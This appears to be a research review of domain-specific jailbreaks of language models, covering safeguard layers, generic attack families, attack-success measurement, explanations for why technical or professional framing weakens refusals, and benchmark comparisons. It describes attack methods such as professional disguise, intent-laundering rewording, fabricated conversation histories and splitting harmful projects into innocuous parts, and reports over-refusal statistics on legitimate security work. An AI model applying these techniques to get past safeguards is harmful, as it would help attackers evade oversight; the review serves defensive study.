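# Domain-specific jailbreaks of language models: mechanisms, measured success and differences from generic jailbreaks

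## What makes a jailbreak domain-specific

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A domain-specific jailbreak uses wording or surrounding material that fits one technical field, such as cybersecurity, chemistry or finance, so that a harmful request looks like ordinary work in that field. Most of the better-known jailbreaks work the same way whatever the request is about. For example, a cipher can hide a question about explosives as well as one about tax fraud.

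The disguise is possible because honest specialists often ask for things that look dangerous. A security consultant, for example, breaks into a client's network because the client has paid for it. A question about how to do this is a dual-use request, since the answer would help an attacker as much as the consultant, and its wording may not show which of them is asking.

### The layers around a deployed model

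Commercial chatbots have safeguards beyond the model itself. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic listed four layers of protection for its Claude Fable 5: safety training of the model, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives much the same list for Astra, the first model OpenAI rates as critically capable in cybersecurity.

Refusal training acts on the model itself, teaching it to decline harmful requests. According to *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026), safety training teaches a model when to withhold information but doesn't make it forget that information. The knowledge stays in the model, and a different context may bring it out. Training can still improve this layer considerably. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers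 have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends also screening the model's intermediate reasoning. At any of these points, the classifier can read either text or the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs.

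Disguising a harmful request as professional work helps an attacker only if the safeguard allows the professional version of that request. Anthropic trains the Fable 5 classifiers to distinguish four kinds of cybersecurity request. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), is routine for professionals but dangerous in the wrong hands. Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work includes debugging. Anthropic intends to block all prohibited uses and, for now, high-risk dual-use work too. It also blocks a large share of low-risk requests as what its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Posing as a professional penetration tester therefore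 gains an attacker nothing, because the classifier is supposed to block real penetration testers as well.

Each of these classifiers also covers only its own field. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, do not cover fraud and scams, though the company runs separate classifiers for some related subjects.

Monitoring takes place after an exchange or across many exchanges. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks and shut down successful ones, according to its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk, and gives its monitoring systems more context on those users. In principle, monitoring should be harder to fool with good technical prose than a filter that sees one message, because a question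 that looks innocent alone may look suspicious alongside others from the same account.

The last layer restricts who may use the model or its most dangerous abilities. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, but released Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. OpenAI similarly limited full use of Astra's cyber capabilities to a small group. Fortune (2026) reported that this group includes the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Access programmes give developers a way to check, outside the conversation, the professional settings that users claim in their prompts.

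Trained refusals and classifiers no longer protect a model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are released. According to the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by attacking them, anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off any classifier.

Even within a single closed model, the strength of protection depends heavily on the field. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's attack work, Davies said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. He called time to break a rough measure, but a thirtyfold gap is hard to explain as noise. He attributes the gap to companies deliberately investing in protection against a narrow set of requests. AISI adds that a field with few benign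 uses may be easier to defend, because the defender can block more of it without hurting anyone.

### Generic jailbreaks

A generic jailbreak works the same way whatever the harmful request is about. The literature has a few large families of them:

- Optimised suffixes are strings of characters, often nonsense to a human reader, that a program finds by automated search and attaches to the request.
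- Role-play places the request inside a story, or gives the model a character to speak as.
- Encoding puts the request into a cipher, an image or a rarely used language, where the model may have had less safety training.
- Gradual escalation opens with harmless questions and approaches the harmful one over several turns.

Attackers mix these freely. Timm and colleagues collected 67 such building blocks, mostly from public sources, and estimated that they can be combined in more than a hundred million valid ways. Their catalogue also includes false appeals to authority, which partly overlap with domain-specific jailbreaks.

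A jailbreak technique is generic if an attacker can reuse it unchanged when the subject of the request changes. A cipher, for example, needs no alteration when the request moves from chemistry to banking. The bare statement "I am a researcher" also fits any subject, which is why Hung and colleagues treat it as a shallow persona, and one that newer models have learned to recognise. A page of genuine-looking material from a chemistry project is domain-specific, because an attacker would have to replace it to ask about banking.

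The check does not settle every case. Hung and colleagues also study conversations in which the professional setting is AI safety research. This setting looks domain-specific because AI safety is a technical field with its own literature. But that literature discusses harms of every sort, so the same setting can introduce a question about almost anything, as a generic jailbreak can.

### Topic, wording and context

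Discussions of specialist misuse often fail to distinguish between a harmful request about a technical field, a request phrased in that field's language, and a request set in a professional context. The example of a locksmith's shop can show how they differ.

Suppose a man asks a locksmith how to get into his neighbour's flat while she is away. The question falls within the locksmith's trade, but it is an explicit request, meaning one that states its harmful aim openly, and any locksmith would refuse it.

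Suppose he instead asks how to open that make of lock without damaging it, phrasing the question as one locksmith would to another, and doesn't mention the neighbour. His aim is the same, but it is now implicit, so the locksmith would have to infer it. *StealthGraph* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models. Its explicit prompts name the harm, while its implicit prompts convey it indirectly, through knowledge of the field.

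A man might bring a locksmith a work order, a letter from a managing agent and a list of flats, and ask in plain words how to open number twelve. He needs no jargon, because the papers give the locksmith a reason to believe that the job is legitimate. Such material around a request is its professional context, which can be as thin as "I'm in the trade myself" or as thick as the whole folder of papers.

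A legitimate professional could use the same terminology and supporting documents as an attacker. A language model that refused everyone who sounded like a chemist or security engineer would be useless to people who do those jobs. Refusing legitimate requests is called over-refusal.

Of the three visits to the shop, only the two with trade wording or professional papers correspond to a domain-specific jailbreak. The blunt question about the neighbour's flat has a specialist topic but no disguise. If a model answers a question like that, its safeguards have a gap that can be exploited without a jailbreak. AISI has seen models answer some malicious requests directly, even in categories that the developer had set out to protect.

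The distinction affects how results should be interpreted. Suppose a model answers harmful chemistry questions more often than harmful everyday ones. Its refusal training may have covered chemistry less thoroughly, the chemical vocabulary may have made the questions look legitimate, or the test may have surrounded them with laboratory paperwork. To find out which, an experimenter has to keep the harmful aim fixed and change one of these factors at a time.

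It is hard to reword a harmful request without changing its aim, because removing the harmful tone can also remove the harmful content. For example, a burglar's request for help picking a lock might be reworded so mildly that the model answers with a history of the pin-tumbler lock, which avoids a refusal but doesn't help the burglar. Zheng and colleagues therefore count a rewording as successful only if the answer would help someone carry out the original purpose.

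### Attack success rate and breadth

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, or ASR. In the definition that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give for a test with repeated attempts, an experimenter takes n harmful requests, allows up to K attempts at each, and counts a request as a success if any one of those attempts works:

ASR = (requests with at least one successful attempt) / n

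A judge decides whether a jailbreak attempt worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of judge: a person, a simple program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model with grading instructions. The experimenter wants to know whether the answer meets a proper definition of harm, and any of these judges can be a poor proxy for that.

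The absence of refusal phrases is a poor measure of whether a jailbreak worked. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three openly available models. The attack's average success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. When the researchers read the final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, which neither refused nor fulfilled it.

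Such mistakes directly affect the reported attack success rate, which is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports the false-positive rate of the judges it compares as well as their accuracy. The same study counts a partially successful jailbreak as a success. This is defensible, but a stricter criterion would give a lower attack success rate for the same answers.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts succeeds about 60% of the time if the attacker can try 90 times, though the attack itself is no better. Real attempts are rarely independent, and some requests are harder than others, so the formula only illustrates the problem. An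 ASR therefore means very little unless the judge and the number of attempts are reported with it. Studies can also use different denominators. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen inputs, divides successful conversations by all conversations, where other studies count requests.

ASR also doesn't measure how much an attacker can do with one working technique. Someone with a harmful project needs accurate answers to many questions in a row, and Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that keeps producing them. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which presents the same project, calls such an attack "a reusable key". The 75% threshold is a convention, and an attack at 74% would be nearly as worrying.

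A narrow jailbreak works on only a few requests. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which reach some specific harmful behaviour, from minor ones, which only unlock requests in the safety margin, most of which were probably harmless. In its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, a technique that works on just one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

"Universal" describes how many requests a jailbreak unlocks, and "generic" describes whether it has to be adapted to the subject. A jailbreak written in the language of one field can be universal within that field but useless outside it. A generic technique may also fail in some fields. Timm and colleagues tested combinations of their building blocks in five fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), and most of the universal jailbreaks they found by random search worked in only one. Success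 in a single field therefore does not prove that an attack was tailored to it, since the safeguards may have been weaker there.

### From blunt requests to specialist test sets

The first widely used test sets for harmful requests hardly covered any of this. AdvBench (2023) and Do-Not-Answer (2024) consist largely of blunt requests on general subjects, which current models can easily recognise. JailbreakBench (2024) has 100 harmful prompts in ten categories, including hacking and fraud, but it was designed to compare attacks under the same conditions, not to test any one profession. Researchers still use these older sets in new work. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, drew their 50 requests from AdvBench in 2026.

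Test sets for particular fields followed from about 2024, with ChemSafetyBench for chemistry, CySecBench for cybersecurity and SOSBench for several sciences. TRIDENT, from 2025, covers three specialised domains but depends heavily on manual work, which makes it hard to expand. Zheng and colleagues built StealthGraph partly to address this problem. It automatically generates prompts for medicine, finance, law and education, in explicit and implicit versions.

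## Why technical framing can weaken refusals: the theoretical explanations

A model that refuses a bluntly worded harmful request may answer the same request when it is phrased in technical language. Researchers have offered several overlapping explanations, and one jailbreak may exploit more than one weakness. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues wrote in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that the field still did not properly understand why safeguards fail against particular jailbreaks. Much of the newer evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can inspect and edit their internal workings.

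### The dual-use dilemma

A developer can't solve the problem by making the model refuse every technical request that could lead to harm, because many of these requests also have legitimate uses. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. Such requests create a dual-use dilemma, since refusing everyone leaves flaws in the owner's code unfixed and answering everyone helps intruders find a way in.

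Linder and colleagues point out that the defensive benefits add up across many ordinary users, while a few capable attackers cause most of the harm. A developer therefore has to weigh many small benefits against a few large losses, which are much harder to estimate.

Linder and colleagues propose grading a request by its technical content rather than by who is asking, which the request may not show. The grade would depend on how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Current models don't follow any rule of this kind consistently. Three leading models refused one version of a request but complied with another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its opening lines.

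### Knowledge that training withholds but does not remove

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and all the explanations below depend on this. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) detected this knowledge with questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. It compared open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the questions in two open models with about eight billion parameters each, reading off a provisional answer at each layer of the network.

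In the multiple-choice format, the models settled on the correct letter around the middle layers, whether or not they refused the open-ended version. In the open-ended format, a refusal built up gradually across the layers. Both patterns appeared in all three fields, even though the models' usual refusal rates differed greatly by field. The study concludes that the effect is caused by the format rather than the subject.

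Changing a request's format adds no jargon and no story about the asker, so it is very different from professional disguise. It can still lead a model to reveal knowledge it would otherwise refuse to share, which suggests that the link between knowledge and refusal is fairly loose. Retained knowledge explains why there is something to extract, but not why technical language in particular would extract it.

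### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The two best-known explanations come from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who traced jailbreaks to the way developers train models.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI method on which GPT-4 builds. In simplified form it is:

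objective = reward for preferred answers − β × (drift from the original model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

The constants β and γ set the weights of the last two terms. Only the first term accounts for safety, while the other two pull the model towards text it would have produced before safety training. Training therefore involves a trade-off between these aims, whatever the model's size.

Professional framing fits this explanation well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims of a research or educational purpose as a case of competing objectives, because they strengthen the model's tendency to help. If this explanation is right, a model may detect that a request is harmful and still answer it.

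The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests that it has never learned to refuse. Requests in technical language are plausibly one such kind. For example, pretraining may include a great deal of analytical chemistry, while the refusal examples put chemical requests in everyday words. If this explanation is right, refusals should be weakest in fields where the model knows a lot and safety training covered little, and adding refusal examples in the field's own language should strengthen them.

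Mismatched generalisation also predicts that some attacks work only on capable models. Wei and colleagues saw this when they put 32 harmful requests into a standard text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, with 91% of outcomes unclear. The stronger GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. By analogy, a jailbreak written in specialist prose would fail on a model too weak to follow that prose.

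In the experiments behind the two explanations, the researchers tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and graded the answers by hand. In one test of competing objectives, an attack that added instructions to the request succeeded on 25% of requests to GPT-4. When the researchers reversed the instructions, it succeeded on none, so the extra text alone did not explain the attack's success.

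Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless request framed the same way. But this training did not protect it from other kinds of attack, at least one of which worked for each of the 32 harmful requests.

Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they call safety-capability parity. In a specialist field such as chemistry, a classifier that can't interpret the technical content has little chance of detecting that a question could lead to harm.

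These results are over three years old, and the researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy. They could confirm their explanations only indirectly because they could not look inside the closed models. Their attacks were also generic, so applying the two explanations to technical framing is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

It is also hard to tell whether a given domain-specific jailbreak exploits competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. Peláez-González and colleagues describe both in terms of regions of the training data. Competing objectives arise where helpful and harmful examples overlap, and mismatched generalisation arises where a model has pretraining data but no safety examples. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for harmful subjects with too few safety examples, where small changes to a prompt can make the model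 answer. A specialist field may contain all three. For instance, a dual-use question about a common drug falls in the overlap, while an obscure branch of the same science may have no safety examples.

### Refusal tied to surface wording

Refusal training might teach a model to react to alarming words instead of to what an answer would enable someone to do. This explanation is a narrower version of mismatched generalisation, and its prediction is more specific. Even without any professional context, the model should answer a harmful request if the alarming words are removed and refuse a harmless one if they are added.

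In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested the first half of this explanation on ten models by rewriting requests to remove openly negative language while keeping their aim. The average attack success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on requests from AdvBench, and from 10.55% to 79.10% on requests from HarmBench, another widely used set. The rewriting also moved real people and institutions into invented settings, such as a game world, so some of the increase may come from the fiction rather than the change in wording.

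Golchin and Wetter also found that the older test sets are repetitive. At a strict similarity threshold, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests nearly duplicate another request. If refusal training examples are similarly repetitive, models have seen harmful aims in only a few stock phrasings, and it would be unsurprising if they learned to recognize the phrasings rather than the aims.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an approved cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained security-sensitive terms, compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The difference persisted when users said they were authorised. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which models infer who is asking, although a careful reader of the request might also discount a claim of authorisation that anyone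 can type.

The result complicates the idea that jargon makes a model less likely to refuse. Many ordinary security terms sound aggressive, so a model may be more likely to refuse a request that reads more like a security engineer's. If models react to surface wording, technical language should help an attacker only in fields whose terms sound milder than their everyday equivalents.

Recent models no longer rely on the crudest keyword matching. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models refuse only 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older set that tests for exaggerated caution, although they still refuse many harmless prompts in newer, harder sets.

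### Technical fluency as a sign of legitimate intent

Hung and colleagues propose that models associate technical fluency with legitimate intent. Models might learn this association because their pretraining data includes academic text and later training rewards helpful answers to sophisticated questions. Technical language would then weaken refusals by making the model more likely to judge that the asker has a good reason for the request.

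There is good evidence that such an estimate exists and affects refusals, at least in one small model. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, extracted 128 numbers from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that capture what the model infers about its user, including whether the user means harm. Across 390 prompts, a prompt's position on a scale from adversarial to benign predicted with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse it.

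The researchers then edited those numbers to make the user look more benign, without changing the request. Refusals of a set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Random edits of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did edits to the user's inferred gender. The user's inferred intent therefore helps cause refusals, but the model still refused most of the requests, so it also responds to their content.

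This experiment has two limits as evidence about technical framing. First, the network represented inferred intent almost the same way as three other user traits: trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, and a conversational rather than hostile manner. The average cosine similarity between the four directions was 0.91, where 1 would mean they were identical. The edit may therefore have made the user seem pleasant as much as innocent. Second, the experiment involved no jargon. It shows that changing what the model infers about the user can weaken refusals, but not that technical language causes such a change.

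Ordinary text can have a similar effect to editing activations. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which a small model saw 24 dual-use requests, each with a benign context, no context and a harmful context. One request was about getting into a locked phone, and the context said whose phone it was. The model refused 33% of the requests with a benign context, 62% with none and 71% with a harmful one. The harmful context added only about two refusals out of 24, so the benign context had the larger effect.

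Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User awareness in frontier models* that some of the most advanced models can also be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher. The effect varies between models and between researchers.

Holmov and colleagues also offer a possible reason why a bare claim to be a professional works poorly. They trained probes, simple detectors that read a model's activations, on explicit statements of users' traits. The probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on other such statements but only 0.43 on traits that Llama-3.1-8B had inferred from natural conversation. The model seems to represent a trait differently when a user states it than when a user displays it. The study's 13 traits did not include occupation, so this evidence is only suggestive for professional context.

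Context can also affect compliance without changing who appears to be asking. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests after different fabricated conversation histories. The models complied 75.3% of the time with no history, 57.8% when the history showed the assistant refusing the request, and 81.0% when it showed the assistant accepting.

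In a smaller control test, models complied much more often after a history in which the assistant had accepted even an unrelated task than after one in which it had refused. The histories changed what the assistant appeared to have done, while the request stayed the same. The models seem to have continued a pattern, which fits the competing-objectives explanation better than the idea that they were judging the user.

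### Refusal as inference: a worked example

A short calculation shows how technical language could weaken refusals even in a model that weighs the evidence perfectly. The example is original to this report, and all its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a language model about a hazardous subject, and 100 of them (1%) are malicious. Half of the malicious askers use blunt wording, compared with 0.5% of the legitimate ones, so a malicious asker is 100 times as likely as a legitimate one to use it. The other half of the malicious askers use technical wording, compared with 10% of the legitimate ones, so a malicious asker is five times as likely to use it. The remaining legitimate askers use other wording.

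If r is the number of times likelier a wording is from a malicious asker, Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone using it is malicious:

p = 0.01r / (0.01r + 0.99)

| Wording | r | Malicious askers | Legitimate askers | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 100 | 50 | about 50 | 50% |
| Technical | 5 | 50 | 990 | 4.8% |

Technical wording still raises the probability of malice, from 1% to 4.8%, but it is much weaker evidence than blunt wording.

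Whether to refuse depends on the costs. Let H be the cost of giving a malicious asker a harmful answer, and B the cost of wrongly refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is better on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means when:

p > B / (B + H)

If a harmful answer is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal (H = 4B), the model should refuse when the probability that the asker is malicious exceeds 20%. It therefore refuses the blunt request and answers the technical one, so all 50 malicious askers who use technical wording get their answer. The model has made no error of reasoning, because refusing everyone who used that wording would have done more harm than answering them.

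If a harmful answer does 99 times as much harm as a legitimate answer does good (H = 99B), the threshold drops to 1% and the model refuses both. Of the 1,040 technical askers it turns away, 990 are legitimate, or about 95%. At least 1% of all askers are malicious, so the model would refuse any request even slightly more likely than average to come from one of them. Anthropic's policy of blocking penetration testing for everyone, including real testers, resembles this second rule.

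The example so far ignores that attackers can adapt. Suppose all 100 malicious askers learn to use technical wording. A malicious asker is then ten times as likely as a legitimate one to use it, but the probability of malice rises only to 9.2%. The 20% rule still lets the technical request through, and now it stops no malicious askers. The rule would catch wording that every attacker uses only if fewer than about 4% of legitimate askers also used it. Attackers are harder to identify when many professionals ask the same question, which is one reason to consider how often legitimate users make a request, as Linder and colleagues do in their framework.

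The example also allows only two responses, a full answer and a refusal. Yang and colleagues record two further outcomes: a limited answer that helps but leaves out the operational detail, and a block by the provider before the model replies. A limited answer can be the best choice. Suppose it gives malicious askers a tenth of the harmful value of a full answer, and legitimate askers lose 30% of the benefit they would lose from a refusal. With H = 99B and the original 1,040 technical askers, the total loss is 4,950B if everyone gets a full answer, 990B if everyone is refused and 792B if everyone gets a limited answer.

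An access programme that checks identities could reduce the share of malicious users. If it cut that share from 1% to 0.1%, the probability that a technical request came from a malicious user would be about 0.5%, low enough for even the stricter rule to allow an answer.

Finally, the calculation treats each request separately, but an attacker can divide a project into parts that each look nearly harmless. According to Linder and colleagues, attackers did this in a real operation known as GTG-1002. Each request may then stay below the threshold, so a safeguard has to add up the harm across requests.

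### Telling the explanations apart

The most informative evidence would show what changes inside a model when it refuses a blunt request but answers a technical version of it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that a model's activations carry one signal for how harmful a request is and another for whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, while persuasive prompts sometimes reversed the harm signal. *HARC* (2026) also found, in five model families, that the two signals diverge in certain layers.

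The explanations make different predictions about these signals, and about what would bring the refusal back:

| Explanation | Harm signal when the technical version succeeds | What should restore the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Stays strong | Removing the added reason to help |
| Mismatched generalisation | Weak, or strong but no longer linked to refusal | Refusal training in the field's own language |
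| Surface wording | Weakens when the alarming words go | Putting those words back, with the context unchanged |
| Fluency as legitimate intent | May stay strong, while the inferred user becomes more benign | Editing the inferred user back to adversarial |

Three of the four explanations allow a strong harm signal, so finding one would not show which of them is correct. The evidence in the last column would distinguish them better. For example, Holmov and colleagues made the user look more benign, but an experimenter could reverse that edit on a successful technical jailbreak. If the model then refused, that would indicate that its inference about the user was an important part of why the jailbreak worked, especially if random edits of the same size did not have the same effect.

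Researchers can partly separate the effects of intent and wording without access to a model's internals. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a dataset that presents each task in benign, dual-use and malicious versions with the same level of detail and complexity, so comparing a model's responses to them shows how much the apparent intent matters. It also includes four paraphrases of each dual-use version, which show how much the wording matters when the intent stays the same.

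The little direct evidence on professional context suggests that wording matters a lot. Hung and colleagues measured how much attention one eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, gave to the sensitive words in 20 harmful requests. Attention stayed high when they placed an academic discussion before the unchanged request, and fell substantially only when they also reworded the request to fit the discussion. This is weak support, because attention is an unreliable guide to what causes an output and the reworded requests contained different words to attend to.

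With commercial models, the refusals an outside tester sees may not come from refusal training. On one set of harmless prompts that look harmful, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent refusals therefore came from the classifier, which may respond to technical language quite differently from the model.

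## Controlled comparisons of generic and domain-specific requests

A harmful request in technical language differs from a blunt everyday one in both its subject and its wording. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs to measure the ASR in four groups of requests:

| | Stated directly | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| General content | A | B |
| Specialist content | C | D |

The effect of the field on direct requests is C − A. Rewording adds B − A to the success of general requests and D − C to that of specialist ones. The difference between those two gains is the interaction:

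interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

A positive interaction means that rewording helps an attacker more in a specialist field than elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that direct requests succeed 5% of the time if they are general and 15% if they are specialist, and that rewording raises these rates to 50% and 60%. Rewording adds 45 percentage points in both cases, so the interaction is zero. Someone who compared only direct general requests with reworded specialist ones would find a gap of 55 points and might attribute all of it to the field, which accounts for only 10.

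Requests need careful sorting into the two rows because a general request can be worded to look like a specialist one. A sensible criterion comes from *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), which classifies a harmful request as complex only if its idea depends on specialised knowledge that a layperson wouldn't know exists. Academic phrasing alone doesn't make a request complex, and doubtful cases go into the simple group.

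*SORRY-Bench* (2024) is a good model for testing how the form of a request affects refusal. It rewrites one fixed set of unsafe requests in different writing styles, persuasive forms, encodings and languages, producing about 8,800 variants. If the rewriting keeps each request's original aim, any change in the refusal rate must come from the form.

A complete two-by-two experiment would not show whether fitting the wording to the field helps a jailbreak succeed unless it also compared technical and non-technical rewordings of the same specialist request. No study described below includes both the complete two-by-two design and this comparison.

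### Cybersecurity against general requests

In *CySecBench*, Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2025) tested one rewording method on both specialist and general requests. They used OpenAI models to generate 12,662 requests for help with cyberattacks, in ten categories such as malware and attacks on industrial control systems. They disguised a sample of these as university teaching material and gave them to the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models of late 2024. They also applied the method to the general requests in AdvBench. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

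| Model | Cybersecurity requests | AdvBench requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 65.4% | 52.5% | 12.9 points |
| Gemini | 88.4% | 50.0% | 38.4 points |
| Claude | 17.4% | 0.96% | 16.4 points |

The cybersecurity requests succeeded more often on all three models, and Wahréus and colleagues suggest that domain-specific jailbreaks may be better at getting past safeguards. The size of the difference depends on how it is measured. Gemini has the largest gap in percentage points, but the odds of success were about 8 times higher for cybersecurity requests on Gemini and about 22 times higher on Claude. Claude's ratio is based on very few AdvBench successes, only five of 520 requests (0.96%).

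The study reports results only for reworded requests, so it fills cells B and D and leaves the cells for direct requests empty. Some of the cybersecurity requests ask how a well-known attack works, which an ordinary security textbook also explains, and a model might have answered them without any disguise. If Gemini would have answered undisguised cybersecurity requests 38 points more often than undisguised general ones, the disguise would have raised its answer rate no more for cybersecurity requests than for general ones.

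Wahréus and colleagues also changed the disguise for AdvBench, removing the references to cybersecurity and no longer asking for code. An attacker would do much the same, so the comparison is realistic, but it changes both the subject and how well the disguise fits the request. The standard for success differed too, because the judge could give a cybersecurity answer a 5 only if it contained executable code. This requirement could have lowered the cybersecurity figures by failing good prose answers, or raised them if the judge rated code as more complete than general answers.

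Smaller problems also make the comparison less clear. AdvBench contains some hacking requests, so it isn't purely general. When Wahréus and colleagues checked 500 of their cybersecurity prompts by hand, they found 29 that were harmless or made no sense. Their paper also gives the test sample as 100 prompts per category in one place and 50 in another, though gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance with either number.

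The same paper also tested an enhanced version of the method, which added generic obfuscation and used other models to improve the answers. This version raised ChatGPT's rate on AdvBench from 52.5% to 78.5%. That 26-point gain is twice the gap between cybersecurity and general requests on ChatGPT, and it required no specialist content. Some of the gain probably came from improving the answers rather than from fewer refusals.

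### Rewording within specialist fields

Zheng and colleagues tested how rewording harmful requests affects attack success when the field stays the same. In each of StealthGraph's four fields (medicine, finance, law and education), one language model rewrote openly harmful requests to hide their aim, and another checked that each rewrite kept the original intent. The researchers put 200 requests of each kind to six models, most of them small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8×7B. An attack counted as successful if at least two of three judge models agreed that the answer served the harmful aim. The researchers later repeated the test on three stronger models: Qwen3.5-Plus, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

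| Requests | Average ASR, six models | Average ASR, three stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (general, direct) | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Do-Not-Answer (general, direct) | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| HarmfulQA (general, direct) | 23.9% | 10.7% |
| Specialist, direct | 15.2% | 5.0% |
| Specialist, reworded | 61.6% | 17.3% |
| Specialist, reworded, preselected | 84.9% | 26.5% |

These results do not clearly show whether the field matters by itself. On the six models, direct specialist requests succeeded about 8 points more often than AdvBench's general requests but about 9 points less often than HarmfulQA's. Whether the field appears to weaken or strengthen refusals therefore depends on the choice of general test set.

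The choice of judge can have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues regraded the answers with StrongREJECT, which scores how concrete and usable a harmful answer is. Success on Do-Not-Answer rose from 5.2% to 19.7%, slightly above the 18.8% for direct specialist requests. It had been 10 points below them in the first grading.

Rewording had a much larger and steadier effect. It raised the success rate by 46 points on average across the six models, and by between 36.5 and 57.5 points on each. On the stronger models it added only 12 points, though it multiplied the success rate by about three and a half, compared with about four on the older ones. An attacker would care most about the absolute rate, and by that measure the stronger models resisted these rewordings far better.

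### The preselected rewordings

The 84.9% figure covers only requests for which a rewording had already succeeded against another model, so it doesn't estimate how often rewording works. During the rewriting stage, Zheng and colleagues tested each candidate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that was not among the six. They allowed up to ten rounds per request and stopped when a rewording succeeded. This happened for only 29% of medical requests and 43% of financial ones, with law and education in between.

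A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. If s is the share of rewordings that succeeded in the trial, then:

overall ASR = s × (ASR of the preselected) + (1 − s) × (ASR of the rest)

The trial success rate averages about 36% across the four fields. If the same share of the full set of reworded requests succeeded in the trial, an overall rate of 61.6% implies that the rewordings that failed the trial succeeded about 48% of the time on the six models. That is still high, but well below 84.9%.

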